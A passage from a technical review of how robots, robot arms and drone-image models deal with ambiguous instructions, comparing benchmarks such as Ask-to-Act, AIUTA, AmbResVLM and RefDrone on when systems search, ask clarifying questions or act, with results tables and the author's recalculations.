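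SG-CoT also completed fewer of the duplicate trials than Inner Monologue, which feeds descriptions of the scene back to the planner as it works. In at least 26 of the 100 trials, SG-CoT asked a question and still failed. The scoring may explain some of these failures, because the planner had to label its question with the type of ambiguity, and a wrong label ended the trial even if the question was sensible.

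The planner detected more duplicates when it could search the graph than when it received the whole graph at once. It detected 52% with a single search and 32% with the whole graph and no search. Searching takes more computation, however, since SG-CoT called the language model about four times per trial and gave it roughly 17 times as much text as Inner Monologue did.

Rana and colleagues don't report the clear trials separately, so it is unclear how often SG-CoT asks needlessly. Their overall detection score for SG-CoT with Gemini is 80%. If that is a plain average of the four groups, SG-CoT handled only about 48% of the clear trials correctly, compared with 58% for Inner Monologue. But the same calculation with the overall completion rates gives 77% for SG-CoT and 69% for Inner Monologue. The two measures should be close for clear trials, since both require the correct result, so at least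 one of the published overall figures is probably not a plain average.

All the trials were simulated and used blocks and bowls that are easy to tell apart. On a real street, the vision-language model that builds the graph might record the two vans as one, and a search for vehicles by the wall would then return a single match. The graph also covers only what the camera has seen, so a planner that finds one mug on the table can't tell whether there is another in the cupboard.

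## Household robots that search, look and ask before fetching

A robot told to "bring the cup" often has to search before it can tell whether the instruction is ambiguous. It may see a red cup on the kitchen counter and not know that there is a green one in the next room. It cannot be sure that only one cup fits the description until it has looked everywhere a cup could be.

A robot asked to fetch a cup has to decide when to stop searching and whether to ask which cup the user means. If it asks early, it can name only the cups it has seen, and the user may answer yes to "Is it the red one?" while thinking of another red cup upstairs. Searching the whole home first lets it ask a better question but makes the user wait longer.

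*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) covers agents that explore a scene to answer questions about it. They failed to recognize ambiguous questions, and the ambiguity made their exploration inefficient and unreliable. Larger models, different prompts and further training helped only superficially, because the models relied on the wording more than on visual input.

### Ask-to-Act

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called Ask-to-Act. A simulated robot starts at a random point in a home and receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table". The user wants one particular cup, but the home contains others that differ in color, location, size or some combination. The researchers used 63 scenes for training and 20 for testing, with 42 object categories such as "red cup"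 and "blue shoe".

At each step, the robot receives a camera image and either asks a question or chooses one of 116 ready-made skills, such as going to the sofa or picking up a named object. It can ask only yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance ("Is it the red cup?"), location ("Is it on the kitchen counter?") or size. A language model plays the user and has a full description of the scene and the target.

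One part of the test uses new scenes. The other, "unseen tasks", also requires more questions than the training tasks did. For example, a robot that learned to choose between two colors may have to choose among three or four.

In the table, the question ratio is the number of questions asked divided by the minimum needed, so 1 is ideal. The last two rows are versions of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model with half a billion parameters.

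| Method | Success, unseen scenes | Question ratio | Success, unseen tasks | Question ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, complete text list of objects, no examples | 56.1% | 3.2 | 47.3% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, complete text list, with examples | 96.2% | 2.3 | 94.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, text list of what it has found so far, with examples | 61.8% | 3.2 | 49.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
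| Small model, supervised training | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |

The task is harder when the robot has not seen every candidate, as the second and third rows show. GPT-4o nearly always brought the right object when it had worked examples and a complete list of objects and their locations. When it had to explore to fill in the list, its success rate fell by 34.4 percentage points on unseen scenes and 45.5 on unseen tasks. Some of that drop probably comes from objects it never found rather than ambiguity it overlooked.

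In tests by Ramrakhya and colleagues, GPT-4o working from camera images did worse than a program that chose one of the matching objects at random and then carried out the rest of the task perfectly. The program succeeded on 37.3% of tasks in unseen scenes and 23.7% of unseen tasks, roughly what random choice would achieve with two or three candidates in the first case and four in the second. GPT-4o asked more questions than it needed, so choosing without asking can't fully explain its low score. It may have asked unhelpful questions, misread the images or failed at some other step.

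### The reported margins

The supervised model learned by copying about 40,000 successful runs. In each run, a program explored until it had seen every surface that could hold an object, and then a language model chose the questions. The model trained with reinforcement learning instead tried actions and questions and received rewards for good ones.

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* reports that its reinforcement-learned model beat all the other methods by 40.3 points on unseen scenes and 19.1 on unseen tasks, but neither number matches a difference between rows of the paper's results table. In the table, the reinforcement-learned model leads the supervised one by 41.6 and 31.1 points, which are also the margins given on the project page. It leads a stronger rival, GPT-4o with the partial text list, by 28.0 and 16.0 points. GPT-4o with the complete list and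 examples beat the reinforcement-learned model on both parts of the test, so the latter leads only among methods that had to explore.

### Rewarding useful questions

At each step, the reinforcement-learned model received the reward

*r* = 10·*S* + 2.5·*G* + *q*·*U* − 0.05·*E* − 0.01

At each step, *S* is 1 if the robot completed the task, *G* is 1 if it reached a subgoal, *U* is 1 if it asked a useful question, and *E* is 1 if it exceeded its question budget. Each is otherwise 0. The value of *q* is 1 divided by the number of questions the task requires, so if identifying the cup takes three questions, each useful one earns a third of a point. The final 0.01 is a penalty applied at every step.

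A language model given the full scene description worked out in advance which questions would be useful. If four cups of different colors stand on one table, asking "Is it the red cup?" earns a reward, but asking "Is it on the table?" earns nothing because the answer is yes for all four.

When Ramrakhya and colleagues rewarded only subgoals, such as reaching the right cup and picking it up, the model succeeded on 34.9% of tasks in unseen scenes and 16.5% of unseen tasks, no better than choosing at random. In unseen scenes it asked 3.8 times as many questions as it needed, but the questions seem not to have helped. A model that could not ask questions had success rates of 33.7% and 22.4%, respectively.

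The subgoal reward fails because it rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-chosen question. The robot gets a reward after a useful question only if it then interprets the answer correctly and goes to the right cup, which rarely happens by chance when there are several questions to ask. When the model was rewarded only for completing the whole task, it never succeeded.

The full reward taught the model to ask useful questions but did little to discourage extra ones. The model earns 10 points for completing a task and loses 0.05 for each question over the budget, so one success outweighs the penalties for more than 150 unnecessary questions. The researchers also trained versions that could ask up to four extra questions without penalty, and these succeeded more often but asked more questions. *Ask4Help*, an earlier method, handles the same trade-off by training a separate policy to decide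 when an agent should ask an expert for help, without changing the agent itself.

Every instruction in Ask-to-Act fits several objects, so the results don't show how often the trained model would ask unnecessary questions in a home with only one cup.

### Checking its own perception before asking

A robot can also misjudge what it has already seen. If it mistakes a light green wall for a blue one, it may ask a pointless question or reject the right picture. In Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues (2025), *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation*, presented at ICCV, the robot questions its own perception before it questions the user. The user says only "Find the picture", and the robot explores a simulated home. Each time it detects a picture, a system called AIUTA takes these steps:

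1. A vision-language model describes the picture. GPT-4o then asks it for missing details, such as what the picture shows.
2. GPT-4o turns the details into checks, such as "Is the wall light blue?" The vision-language model has to answer yes, no or "I don't know".
3. The system calculates how uncertain each answer is and drops the doubtful details.
4. GPT-4o scores how well the remaining description matches what the user has said so far. At 7 or above, the robot stops, because it takes this to be the right picture. Below 5, it moves on without asking. In between, it asks the user a question and remembers the reply.

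The uncertainty in step 3 is the entropy of the three possible answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

*u* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃) / ln 3

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90, "no" 0.08 and "I don't know" 0.02, *u* is 0.34 and the system keeps the detail. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, *u* is 0.86, which is above the threshold of 0.75, so the system drops the detail.

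The robot can also use the user's replies to avoid later questions. Once the user has said the picture is black and white, the robot can skip a colorful one without asking.

Taioli and colleagues tested AIUTA on 1,649 searches in homes with an average of about five other objects of the same type as the target. The table shows success rates for object types in the trained methods' training data, for familiar types under new names, and for new types.

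| Method | What it receives | Familiar types | New names | New types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | Full description | 6.6% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| PSL | Full description | 8.8% | 8.9% | 4.6% |
| OVON | Type of object | 8.2% | 15.9% | 2.6% |
| VLFM | Type of object | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| AIUTA | Type of object, plus replies | 7.4% | 14.4% | 6.7% |

AIUTA uses VLFM to navigate, so the last two rows show the benefit of adding the checks and questions. But AIUTA led only on new types of object, and its success rates were low throughout. In its successful searches, it asked between 1.1 and 1.7 questions on average.

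Monolithic and PSL received a full description at the start and also failed most of the time, so missing information from the user can't be the main reason for the failures. Many probably happened because the robot didn't find or recognize the target. The researchers chose 40 searches in which the robot was able to detect the target, and AIUTA succeeded in 17 of them (42.5%) with a simulated user and 17 with real people answering.

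The self-checks helped little without the rule for skipping poor matches. On a separate set of searches, AIUTA without either succeeded 9.2% of the time and asked 3.6 questions per successful search. Adding the self-checks alone raised these figures to 9.9% and 4.6. With both, it succeeded 14.5% of the time and asked 1.7 questions per successful search.

AIUTA judges each object separately, so it can stop at the first picture that fits the user's replies even if another picture in the next room also fits. *Context-Nav* (2026) shows example runs from the same benchmark in which AIUTA and PSL ran out of time or stopped at a different object of the same type as the target.

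*ProCompNav* (2026) presents a robot that first collects a pool of candidates, then asks yes-or-no questions about attributes that some of them have and others lack. If three of the five cups in a home are red, "Is it red?" rules out at least two whatever the user answers, but a robot can choose that question only after it has found the cups. The robot succeeded more often than AIUTA on all three groups of objects, and it asked fewer questions than a version that collected the same pool but wrote its questions for each candidate separately.

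### Moving the camera or asking the user

Liu and Yang tested a robot with a real arm and a camera that moves with it. At each step, a vision-language model decides whether to take another view, ask the user or select an object. They compared this robot with two that could ask but could not take another view, and one that selected an object immediately. Each robot had one trial in each of nine tabletop scenes.

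The robot that could move its camera resolved all nine scenes, the two fixed-view robots that asked questions resolved seven each, and the one that selected immediately resolved two. In five scenes, the target was in the first view but a detail was hidden or too small to read. The two robots that asked questions resolved all five with one question per scene. The moving robot also resolved all five, without asking, but it needed 16 new views to tell which of two books with the same title was the first volume.

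Being able to move did make a difference in the two scenes where the target was out of view. In one, the user wanted a box of digestive tablets, and a fixed-view robot asked about the two boxes it could see. The user chose "the white object on the left", which was the wrong medicine. A question that offers only the visible candidates can lead the user to accept one of them. The moving robot explained that it couldn't see the tablets, and after the user repeated the name, it searched and found them. In the other scene, the fixed-view robots selected a visible box without asking.

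In the remaining two scenes, three medicine boxes were in view and only the user could say which one to take. The moving robot read the labels, then offered the medicines by name. One of the fixed-view robots asked about "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". When the user replied with the name of the medicine, the robot repeated its question. All three robots that asked still resolved both scenes.

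Each robot had only one trial in each scene, so these counts illustrate when looking helps but can't give reliable error rates. Nor can the single example run in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), where a mobile robot found several similar food items on a bread stand and asked the user which one they wanted before picking it up.

### Finding a target through questions

A robot that fails in a simulated home may have searched badly or asked badly. *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (2026) separates the two by testing a robot's questions without the navigation, using pictures of objects edited to look like the target. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, also removed the search by showing a model all the candidates at once, in a grid of 12 to 18 pictures of dogs, baskets or abstract shapes. The model had to identify the pictures that a partner, played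 by GPT-5.4, was referring to.

The researchers tested eight models with 536 descriptions from games between people. Each model had to choose the right picture under four conditions: with a full description and no questions allowed, with the same description and the option to ask questions, with one vague detail and the option to ask questions, and with no description, so that it had to ask yes-or-no questions. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

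| Model | Full description, no questions | Full description, questions allowed | Vague detail, questions allowed | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 71.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 69.4% | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.8% | 65.3% | 54.5% | 37.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0% | 60.0% | 58.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 48.8% | 50.5% | 44.0% | 23.9% |
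| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.9% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 33.6% | 35.0% | 35.3% | 21.6% |

Every model did worst when it could identify the target only by asking questions, although the models asked the most questions in that condition. They had up to ten turns, and in principle five well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of 18 pictures, since each can halve the number that remain.

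The gaps that Wang and Rambow report imply that people chose the right picture about 97% of the time in the original games. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 6.8 points lower when it had a full description and could ask questions. The human figure is probably inflated because the researchers kept only games in which the players had done well. In the questions-only condition, the models scored 37 to 83 points below the human figure, but nobody tested people in that condition, so the human and model scores come from different tasks.

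The questions-only condition leaves out the description and also limits the partner's answers to "yes", "no" or "unclear", whereas in the other conditions the partner could reply in sentences. The vague-detail condition is closer to a user who says "bring the cup" and can then explain which cup they mean. In that condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well as with a full description. The robot in Ask-to-Act also starts with a vague request, but it receives only yes-or-no answers.

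GPT-5.5's small lead in the questions-only condition may partly be because it reasons before answering by default, while GPT-5.4 doesn't. When Wang and Rambow turned on medium reasoning for GPT-5.4 on the abstract shapes, its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 60.7% with a full description and questions allowed, but only from 50.6% to 52.4% without questions. They didn't test GPT-5.4 with reasoning in the questions-only condition.

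The models were also overconfident, especially when they started with only a vague detail or none. A robot that stopped asking once its stated confidence passed a fixed level would therefore often stop too soon, unless it set that level from past errors, as conformal prediction does. The models could revise earlier choices during the conversation, but did so only 49 times in the main tests, and 26 of those revisions corrected a mistake.

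## Robot arms whose models turn instructions into movement

A planner or a dialogue model can ask a question because it produces text. Many newer robot arms instead run on a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements directly. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze2Act*, describe the standard model as a function

*a* = *f*(*l*, *o*, *s*)

where *l* is the instruction, *o* is the camera view, *s* is the robot's own position, and *a* is a short sequence of movements.

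The output *a* cannot contain a question. If a user says "give me the mug" and there are two mugs on the table, the model can only move the arm towards one mug, the other, or neither. A hesitant or failed grasp doesn't tell the user that two mugs fit the description. Whenever such a model carries out an ambiguous instruction, it therefore chooses an object without asking. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this approach "Listen-and-Act" in *Ask-to-Clarify*.

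People are likely to give these robots incomplete instructions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed people demonstrations of tasks and asked how they would tell another person to do them. As the tasks became more complex, people left more for the listener to work out. In simulation, vision-language-action models coped fairly well with phrases that depended on the scene, such as "the bin on the left", but did much worse when the instruction left out part of the task. Each task had one intended result, so the study doesn't show what the models do when two objects fit the description equally well.

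### Following the scene or the words

Researchers can still record which object the arm goes to. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of robot-arm exercises. In each task, the arm has to pick up a named item, such as the butter, which was always in the same place during training. The researchers swapped that item with another, kept the instruction the same, and noted where the gripper first closed.

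Five of the models closed the gripper where the item had been during training in 796 of 800 episodes, and never on the item itself. The sixth, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and on the item in 42.

An arm that returns to the old position might be repeating the movement it learned for that scene, regardless of the words, or it might be using the words only to retrieve the place where the butter used to be. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues left the training scene unchanged and asked for a different item in it. If the arm followed the scene, it would go to the item originally requested there. If it used the words to retrieve a place, it would go where the new item had stood in that item's own training task, even though something else was there now. If it matched the words to the image, it would go to the new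 item.

| Model | Episodes | Original item's place | New item's old training place | New item itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA completely ignored the new request, and SmolVLA mostly ignored it. The three π models moved in a different direction when the wording changed, but they usually went to a location from training instead of to the requested item. The gripper closed on the requested item twice in 1,000 episodes.

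Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in OpenVLA-OFT on a real arm. The signals that reached its movement component were more than 98% similar whether the instruction named an apple, a peach or an orange. The model failed all 160 trials, though every instruction was clear.

These experiments measure weak grounding rather than ambiguity, since only one object fitted the request and the arm usually went somewhere else. If two mugs fitted, the same bias would probably lead the arm to the one standing where the mug stood in training, whichever one the user meant. This bias would differ from the preference for large and central objects in visual question answering. Zhang and colleagues didn't test instructions that fit two objects.

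The habit is also weaker in some settings. In two other groups of LIBERO tasks, the five models that never reached a swapped item reached the moved target in 23% to 49% of episodes in one group and 71% to 90% in the other. In a separate test, π0.5 reached every object that the researchers had moved by less than 20 cm, but only 24% of those moved by more than 30 cm.

### Locating an object but reaching elsewhere

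π0.5 often went to the wrong place even though it had located the right object. When an item moved, the model's attention from the item's name shifted to the new position. The instruction can affect the arm's movement by two routes. It can act through the image, where the name picks out the matching region, or it can act on the movement directly.

Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn in 200 episodes with swapped items. They counted only successes that a position habit could not explain. By this count, the unmodified model reached the item 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the model still reached the item in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route. The habit is hard to notice there because the item is in its usual place.

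Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct route, without retraining, raised the share of swapped items that π0.5 reached from 22.0% to 52.6% across ten tasks. A correction like this could help an arm reach an object that fits the words, but it wouldn't detect a second object that also fits.

Success on a familiar task is also poor evidence that a model used the instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that, without an instruction, π0.5 completed 31.6% of tasks in a LIBERO group where the scene gives strong clues to the goal and 5.8% in a group where the scene leaves the goal open. With the instruction, it completed more than 90% in both groups.

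### Wrong objects under clear instructions

Zuo and colleagues tested language-only control on a real humanoid robot, with two or three similar objects in each scene and 50 trials per task. The model, GR00T N1.5, reached for the intended cup in 44% of trials, the intended bread in 28% and the intended fruit in 30%. Random choice would pick the intended object in 33% to 50% of trials. The model failed to reach for the intended object in 99 of 150 trials (66%). Its wrong-object rate is therefore at most 66%, because the failures would also include any trials in which the arm reached for nothing.

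The researchers call these tasks "ambiguous", but they gave the language-only model specific instructions, such as one for the "blue patterned cup". The 66% therefore also reflects the model's weak ability to match descriptions to objects. The model had learned from only about 50 demonstrations for each type of object, so more training might lower the figure.

Two other versions used a separate model to turn the words into an outline of the target. One reached the intended cup in 96% of trials and the intended fruit in 66%, but the intended bread in only 36%. The other's rates were 82%, 80% and 40%. All three versions used the same underlying movement model, so part of the original version's error came from linking the words to the object.

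With the researchers' own system, the user wears gaze-tracking glasses and says a keyword while looking at the target, and the system outlines the matching object in the robot's camera view. This raised the rates to 92% for cups, 98% for bread and 100% for fruit. But the system identifies the object by comparing its appearance in the user's view and the robot's, then keeping the best match. It could still choose the wrong one of two identical mugs, and it wouldn't report that they matched almost equally well.

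A user who sees the arm heading for the wrong object may not be able to redirect it. In 30 trials, the user changed the target after the arm had started moving. The gaze system completed the new task 14 times, while the two versions that relied on object outlines generated from words completed it 4 and 5 times.

*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) tests a vision-language-action model on descriptions that depend on size or position. In new examples of the benchmark's manipulation tasks, the model went to the wrong target 38.2% of the time. When the request changed but the layout was familiar from training, the rate was 68.1%, even after extra training of the model's vision-language component. In one case, the requested object was the largest food item, a box of oatmeal, but the arm reached for a bag of chips, the target of the original training instruction.

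Asking the user won't fix errors like these. If the user answers "the blue one", the arm still has to reach the blue one.

### Detecting ambiguity before the arm moves

One remedy is to put a model that can write questions in front of the one that moves the arm. Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, built AmbResVLM by training a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to take these steps:

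1. List the objects that the instruction involves.
2. Judge whether the instruction is ambiguous in this image, and explain why.
3. If it is, write a question for the user.
4. Use the reply to update the list, then mark each object's location in the image for the software that controls the arm.

They tested it on simulated blocks and bowls and on photographs of an office and a kitchen. Each set had 800 image-instruction pairs, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous instructions overall. Abrini and Chetouani later ran a version of CLUE on the same data. The table gives detection rates and the false alarm rates implied by the published precision, assuming half of the test instructions were ambiguous.

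| System | Simulation: detected | Simulation: false alarms | Photographs: detected | Photographs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbResVLM | 97% | 90% | 78% | 85% |
| AmbResVLM, two examples in the prompt instead of training | 37% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| KnowNo, given a correct list of objects | 96% | 100% | 81% | 91% |
| CLUE, answering in words | 99% | 0% | 64% | 7% |

AmbResVLM detected most ambiguous instructions because it flagged nearly everything. On the photographs, it flagged clear instructions slightly more often than ambiguous ones. Chisari and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards asking when in doubt, and point out that it prevents some failures but requires extra effort from the user. CLUE distinguished the two kinds of instruction much better, but missed about a third of the ambiguous ones in the photographs. Each set contains only 40 images, with 20 instructions per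 image, so a few unusual scenes could change these rates considerably.

CLUE's original detector uses attention from a layer near the middle of the model. It takes the attention from the instruction's words to each cell of a 32 × 32 grid over the image and averages it into a single map. A small neural network then turns the map into a probability that the instruction is ambiguous.

Another version used the same half of the model's layers but answered "yes" or "no" in words. On 200 new pairs based on real photographs, it detected 88% of the ambiguous instructions, about the same as the attention detector's 87%, but wrongly flagged about 23% of the clear ones, compared with 41%. Using all the layers raised the false alarm rate to about 54%. The attention maps of the version that answers in words are too noisy to show which objects the instruction could mean, which is information that could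 help a robot phrase its question.

In CLUE's 2,000 simulated training scenes, the ambiguous instructions name an object that appears twice, and the clear ones name an object that appears once. Neither kind includes partial descriptions like "the vehicle by the wall". Abrini and Chetouani tested the detector and the dialogue component separately, without a robot arm. After the user had answered every question, the dialogue component located the right object 75.7% of the time.

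### Why success rose on real arms

Chisari and colleagues also tested AmbResVLM with a real arm, and the average success rate rose from 69.6% to 97.1%. The arm ran on TAPAS-GMM rather than a vision-language-action model. TAPAS-GMM learns a movement relative to the objects involved, here from five demonstrations per task. They ran each method 20 times on each of three tasks, such as placing a cup on a tray, under each of four conditions, for 240 trials per method.

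The comparison method found the target by its visual similarity to the object in the demonstrations, so the user could not control which object it chose. If the demonstrations used a blue cup and the user asked for the yellow one, the arm still took the blue one. In one of the four conditions, the user asked for a different object from the one in the demonstrations. The comparison method succeeded in 6 of those 60 trials, and AmbResVLM succeeded in 58. That condition accounts for 52 of AmbResVLM's 66 additional successes.

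Most of the improvement therefore came from using words to select the object, not from noticing ambiguity. The version of AmbResVLM that relied on examples in the prompt was no better than chance at detecting ambiguity, yet it completed 156 of the 160 trials with cups and bowls. It failed the third task mainly because it couldn't locate the baking tray. Chisari and colleagues don't report how often the robot asked a question in these trials.

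The robot in Lin and colleagues' experiments had to resolve an ambiguous instruction in every trial of the main comparison. The user might say "Put the fruit on the plate" when there are several fruits on the table, and the robot has to find out which one. A small vision-language model handles the conversation, and a separate component produces the movements. The vision-language model writes a special marker to show that an instruction is ambiguous, that the user has resolved it, or that the robot should act or refuse. Software reads the marker and keeps the arm still until the marker shows that the robot should act.

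In the original version of the study, the robot completed 152 of 160 trials across eight tasks. A π0 model that received the clear instruction from the start completed 134. Most of this gap came from stacking blocks, which requires precise movement, and π0 had nothing to ask about, so the gap doesn't measure the value of asking. In another 30 trials, the requested object was missing, and the robot refused every time.

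Training can also destroy a model's ability to ask. When the researchers trained the language component along with the movement component, the robot failed all 60 trials, including the 30 with clear instructions. When they left the language component unchanged during movement training, the robot completed 28 of 30 trials with ambiguous instructions and 27 of 30 with clear ones. A later version of the study, with 11 tasks, reports that even partial retraining for movement erased the ability to hold a dialogue. A vision-language-action model may therefore be unable to ask questions even if the model it was built from could.

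The study gives no false alarm rate. The robot completed 27 of 30 clear tasks, but it may have asked needless questions first. In the later version, all 1,150 training dialogues begin with an ambiguous instruction. Abrini and Chetouani pointed out the same weakness in other systems that learn from recorded conversations. The robot may also have learned to ask whenever it hears "the fruit", without checking how many fruits are on the table.

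### Comparing possible movements

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, check an arm's possible movements before it carries one out. Their movement model learns from demonstrations and can propose a different movement each time it runs. It receives camera images but no instruction, so the words matter only in the checking:

1. The movement model proposes ten sequences of movements.
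2. Another model predicts what the cameras would show after each one.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted result in a sentence, such as "the robot places the cup in the left bin". The system groups descriptions with the same meaning and keeps one from each group.
4. A vision-language model scores the remaining descriptions against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above".
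5. As in KnowNo, the system keeps every option that passes a threshold, acts if one movement remains and asks the user if several options do. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm, and later learns from the correction.

The system also sets its threshold with conformal prediction, but by a stricter rule. When several options are acceptable, KnowNo needs to keep only one, while Yuan and colleagues require the system to keep them all. Suppose "move the cup to a bin" fits two bins, scored 0.6 and 0.3. KnowNo would calibrate with 0.6, while this system would use 0.3. Using the lower score lowers the threshold, so the system is more likely to keep both bins and ask.

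The system also considers what the user might mean before it scores the movements:

*p*(option | instruction) = Σ *p*(option | intent) × *p*(intent | instruction)

For example, a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed movements lead to the right-hand hole. Direct scoring strongly favors that hole. If the model first estimates a 20% chance that the user is left-handed, "none of the above" receives a score of about 0.2, which may be enough to make the robot ask a question. Adding this estimate could help with an arm that always proposes the same mug.

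The researchers calibrated the system on 80 examples, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. One test used a single cup and two bins, with 20 clear instructions and 20 ambiguous ones. The table shows the results for the ambiguous instructions.

| System | Succeeded | Carried out a wrong action | Asked for help it needed | Asked for help it did not need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checker without calibration | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
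| Calibrated, with questions | 13 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Calibrated, after learning from corrections | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Calibration and questions reduced wrong actions from 8 to 2. Further training increased successes but also raised wrong actions to 4, although with only 20 trials that increase could be chance. Wrong actions include failed placements as well as choices of the wrong bin. With clear instructions, the calibrated system asked for unnecessary help once in 20 trials.

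As with KnowNo, the 85% target is an average, so the system could meet it and still overlook many ambiguous instructions. The guarantee also assumes that the predicted results match what the arm would do and that the descriptions are accurate.

All the ambiguity in the real-arm tests was about where to put an object, not which object to pick up. Two similar mugs would be a harder test. If two movements were both described as "the robot picks up the white mug", step 3 would merge them into one option, and the arm could take either mug without asking.

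## Finding described vehicles and people in drone images

Drones face the same problem as the robot with two white mugs, but with more objects to choose from. A drone above a car park may have dozens of white cars in view, and "the white car" could mean any of them. Researchers have tested whether models can find the vehicles and people that a phrase describes in drone images, but mostly with phrases that cover every matching object. The closest experiments on commands that mean one vehicle among several come from research on self-driving cars.

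### Small objects seen from above

In the drone images that Tian, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected from 22 public datasets for *UniRef-UAV*, an object fills 1.3% of the picture on average, compared with 10.1% in gRefCOCO, the collection of ground-level photographs with phrases for groups. Many vision-language models also shrink an image before processing it (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *RefDrone*). If a model shrinks an image from 2,000 pixels wide to 500, a van that was 40 pixels long becomes 10 pixels long.

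At the size vehicles appear in drone images, a roof rack or the lettering on a door disappears, and light grey can pass for white. "The van with the ladder on its roof" may single out one vehicle for a person in the street, but not for a drone whose camera can't resolve the ladder. *AerialVG* (2025) emphasizes position because appearance alone often can't distinguish similar objects from the air. But a van on the left of the image can be on the right after the drone turns around.

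Training on ordinary photographs doesn't prepare a model well for drone images. *RefAerial* (2026) reports that methods developed for ground-level images do much worse on aerial ones because objects vary so much in size. Tian and colleagues tested a detector on drone images and found that it marked exactly the right objects for 11.6% of queries when trained on gRefCOCO, which contains ordinary photographs, and 46.6% when trained on their drone images.

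The objects that fit a description can also change during a flight. "Car waiting at red light" might fit six cars at one moment and none after the light changes. For *AerialMind* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Liang and colleagues had annotators mark when each object in a drone video starts and stops fitting a description.

### Returning a set or a best match

Suppose a detector scores each object separately against "the vehicle by the wall", so the scores need not add up to 1. It gives the white van 0.82, the grey van 0.74 and the truck 0.10. A best-match model returns the white van. A *set-prediction* model returns every object above a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.6 it returns both vans. If no object scores above 0.6, it returns nothing, which a best-match model can't do.

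Tian and colleagues built a model of this kind, UAV-URNet, on the Grounding DINO detector and used a threshold of 0.6. Such a model can still leave out a candidate that scores below the threshold. If the grey van had scored 0.55, the model would have drawn one box, around the white van, just as a best-match model would.

### RefDrone

Sun and colleagues took their images from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs made for object detection. They kept images with at least three objects and ignored objects smaller than 64 pixels in area. The resulting dataset, RefDrone, has 17,900 expressions for 8,536 images. About 63% of the expressions describe several objects, 32% describe one, and 5% (847 expressions) match no object in the image. The paper reports an average of 3.8 objects per expression, although its totals give about 3.6. The most for a single expression is 242.

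GPT-4o wrote the expressions by grouping objects and giving a reason for each group, such as "the white cars line up at the intersection". Another GPT-4o step checked that each expression was accurate and fitted only the chosen objects, and people reviewed the results. An expression that repeatedly failed these checks was labeled as matching nothing. Since an expression could fail by fitting too many objects, some of those labeled this way may fit something in the image.

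The benchmark scores models in two ways. Object-level F1 scores individual boxes, so a model that finds 30 of 40 cars gets credit for the 30. Image-level accuracy, *A*, counts an answer as right only if the boxes match all the described objects, or if there are no boxes when nothing in the image fits the description.

Sun and colleagues publish no separate scores for expressions with one, several and no matching objects. However, they also report an image-level F1, *F*, which gives no credit for correct empty answers. Comparing it with *A* shows how many of those there were. The share of all expressions for which the model marked exactly the right objects is

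*t* = *F*(1 − *A*) / (2(1 − *F*))

and *A* − *t* is the share that it correctly left empty. For a model called CogVLM, *F* is 0.3073 and *A* is 0.1815, so *t* is 0.1816. That leaves no correct empty answers, apart from rounding. The last column of the table applies this calculation to other models, assuming that the test expressions match nothing as often as those in the whole dataset.

| Model | Whole answer right | Object-level F1 | No box when nothing matches (estimate) |
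|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 18.2% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Qwen-VL | 10.1% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Grounding DINO | 7.6% | 2.0% | 93% |
| Qwen-VL, trained on RefDrone | 11.2% | 14.1% | 0% |
| Grounding DINO, trained on RefDrone | 22.3% | 32.0% | 89% |
| NGDINO, trained on RefDrone | 23.9% | 34.4% | 90% |
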